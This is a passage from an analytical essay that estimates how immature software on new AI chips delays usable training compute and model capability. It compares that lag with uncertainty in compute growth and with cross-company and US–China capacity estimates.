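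AI-written kernels could shorten the lag to a few months and nearly remove the delay, but this gain too would come only once, because utilisation has a ceiling. In the two-year cycle, the delay peaks at three months, above its average, just before the one-year lag ends, when 70% of the fleet runs at 34% utilisation.

A slowdown in purchases has the opposite effect. If a company stops buying chips when half of its fleet is new, its peak capacity stays flat, but its useful work still rises about 1.23× as the software matures. A forecaster who counts only chips would miss this growth. Epoch AI notes that recent sales figures may reflect a lull between generations, because NVIDIA had booked no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. Such a lull would give Blackwell's software time to mature.

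When compute grows more slowly, the same gap in utilisation takes longer to make up. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's spending that the company's compute stock was growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, the gap from an average utilisation of 44% would take 3.1 months to make up instead of two. But the new generation would need more than ten months to reach half of the fleet, compared with seven at 3.3×, and by then its software would be more mature.

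### Compared with uncertainty about growth

Epoch AI's estimate of 4.17× a year for training compute has a 10th percentile of 3.74× and a 90th percentile of 4.62×. The difference looks small but compounds:

(4.62 / 3.74)⁵ ≈ 2.9

After five years, the high estimate is 2.9 times the low one. At 4.17× a year, that gap equals about nine months of growth, compared with four months for a run on immature software and two months for a fleet that is half new.

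This comparison somewhat favors the growth estimate's critics, because immature software can only lower compute, while the growth rate could turn out higher or lower. After five years, the 10th percentile is 1.7 times below the median, slightly more than the 1.6-fold loss in the GPT-3 case. The loss for a whole fleet is 1.23×, and the gap between the median and the 10th percentile reaches that size in less than two years, so software lag matters most in forecasts for the next year or two.

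The percentiles also understate the uncertainty about growth, because they only measure how much the fitted trend varies with the sample of models. They leave out the effect of choosing which models and years to fit. Growth of 5× a year instead of 4.17× makes a forecast 2.5 times as large after five years. For chip sales, growth of 3.3× a year instead of 2.5× makes it 4 times as large over the same period.

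A change in the trend would have an even larger effect. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and deploying it, because companies have to build data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. It estimated that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035, which is much longer than a software delay of a few months.

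### Where the error is larger

The formula gives little information about when the first large run on a new rack will finish. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had sold Blackwell chips equivalent to about 3.5 million H100s by the end of June 2025, but by August nobody had completed a large training run on GB200 racks. Patel and Nishball thought then that the GB200 was taking only slightly longer to become usable than earlier generations had, and they expected its software to improve considerably by the end of the year.

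A forecaster who expected a four-month run to start as soon as racks shipped in volume, in the first quarter of 2025, would have predicted a finished model between May and July. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model known to have trained entirely on these racks, came out seven to nine months later, in February 2026. Low utilisation can't explain most of the delay, because dense models already ran at nearly their later speed in July 2025. A forecaster needs a separate allowance for faulty racks and construction, but only when predicting the date of that first run, because until then companies could train on older chips and use the new ones for smaller jobs.

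Counting FP4 peaks as training compute can cause an even larger error. The GB300's dense FP4 peak is 15,000 TFLOP/s, so a forecaster who assumes 40% utilisation expects 6,000 TFLOP/s. That is 3.6 times NVIDIA's record of 1,648 TFLOP/s for DeepSeek-V3 on that chip. At a growth rate of 4.17× a year, this error moves the forecast by eleven months, and better software will remove only a small part of it.

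IFP, a US think tank, wrote that some developers might use Blackwell's low-precision features in 2026, but that there was not yet evidence of anyone doing so at scale. NVIDIA has since trained its Nemotron 3 models in the low-precision FP4 format, but the format's measured speedup on Llama 3 8B was 1.6 times, compared with a theoretical four times.

Attention on the B200 benefits even less, because converting the softmax weights to FP4 takes too long. *Attn-QAT* predicts that on Rubin, which computes exponentials faster, a kernel that mixes FP4 and FP8 will run around twice as fast as a pure BF16 kernel.

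Comparisons between companies or countries are also more sensitive to utilisation than trends are. A constant error cancels out when forecasters compare one year with the next, but not when they compare two sides that use different chips in the same year. In May 2026, AMD's MI355X counted as 1.12 B200s by peak 8-bit performance but served DeepSeek V4 at a quarter to a fifth of the B200's throughput. For that workload, the count overstated the MI355X's capacity by a factor of 4.5 to 5.6, equal to at least 15 months of growth in global capacity. By August, AMD had closed most of the gap.

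Much smaller differences can change a ranking of data centres. Epoch AI lists Google's Papillion site as the largest AI data centre in August 2024, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Three weeks later, SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 became the largest, with 100,000. If Google's software reached 1.25 times the share of peak performance that the software at Colossus did, the two sites did the same amount of useful work.

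Ignoring the software lag probably overstates China's usable compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia as 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on its Ascend chips. Epoch AI puts that at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. But it describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years. If Huawei's chips reached half the utilisation of NVIDIA's, the site would do 3.5% as much useful work as Colossus 2.

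The effect on national totals is smaller, because China also uses NVIDIA chips. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If Chinese designs supplied half of China's share and ran at half the usual utilisation, the American lead would be 9.6 to 1 instead of 7.2 to 1, a difference of about three months of growth at 3.3× a year. IFP estimated that with access to Hopper chips, Chinese laboratories could build training supercomputers as capable as American ones at 50% extra cost. Counting Blackwell by its FP4 peak would make that premium look far too low.

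### From compute to capability

A delay in compute can cause a shorter delay in capability. The formula assumes that a company waits until it has more chips, but it could train for longer on the chips it has. A run that takes 100 days at 54% utilisation takes 159 days at 34%, so the model arrives two months late instead of four.

A company can also give training a larger share of its chips. Raising that share from a fifth to a quarter would make up for an average utilisation of 44%. In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI expected that if chip purchases slowed, laboratories could keep increasing training compute by 5× a year for another one to two years by shifting chips to training. This shift leaves fewer chips for serving customers and running experiments.

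A company can rent more chips instead of waiting for better software. Patel and Nishball calculated that training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in FP8 would have cost $218,000 with the January 2024 software and $162,000 with the December version. Training the same model without waiting would therefore have cost 35% more, provided the chips were available.

Algorithms keep improving in the meantime. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and training compute grows 4.17× a year, effective compute grows about 11.8× a year. The delay for a run at 34% then falls from 3.9 months to:

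ln(54 / 34) / ln(11.8) ≈ 0.19 years, or 2.2 months

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A 2.2-month delay is worth 2.6 points at the faster rate and 1.1 at the slower one. For comparison, OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini, which came out three months earlier. Capability doesn't follow training compute in a fixed ratio, since a new training method more than doubled the pace of improvement.

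Slow software can delay capability by more than 2.2 months, because that figure assumes that algorithms improve at their usual rate. Researchers run their experiments on the same chips, so lower utilisation means fewer experiments and probably slower algorithmic progress. A company couldn't make up for the extra delay this would cause by extending the final run.
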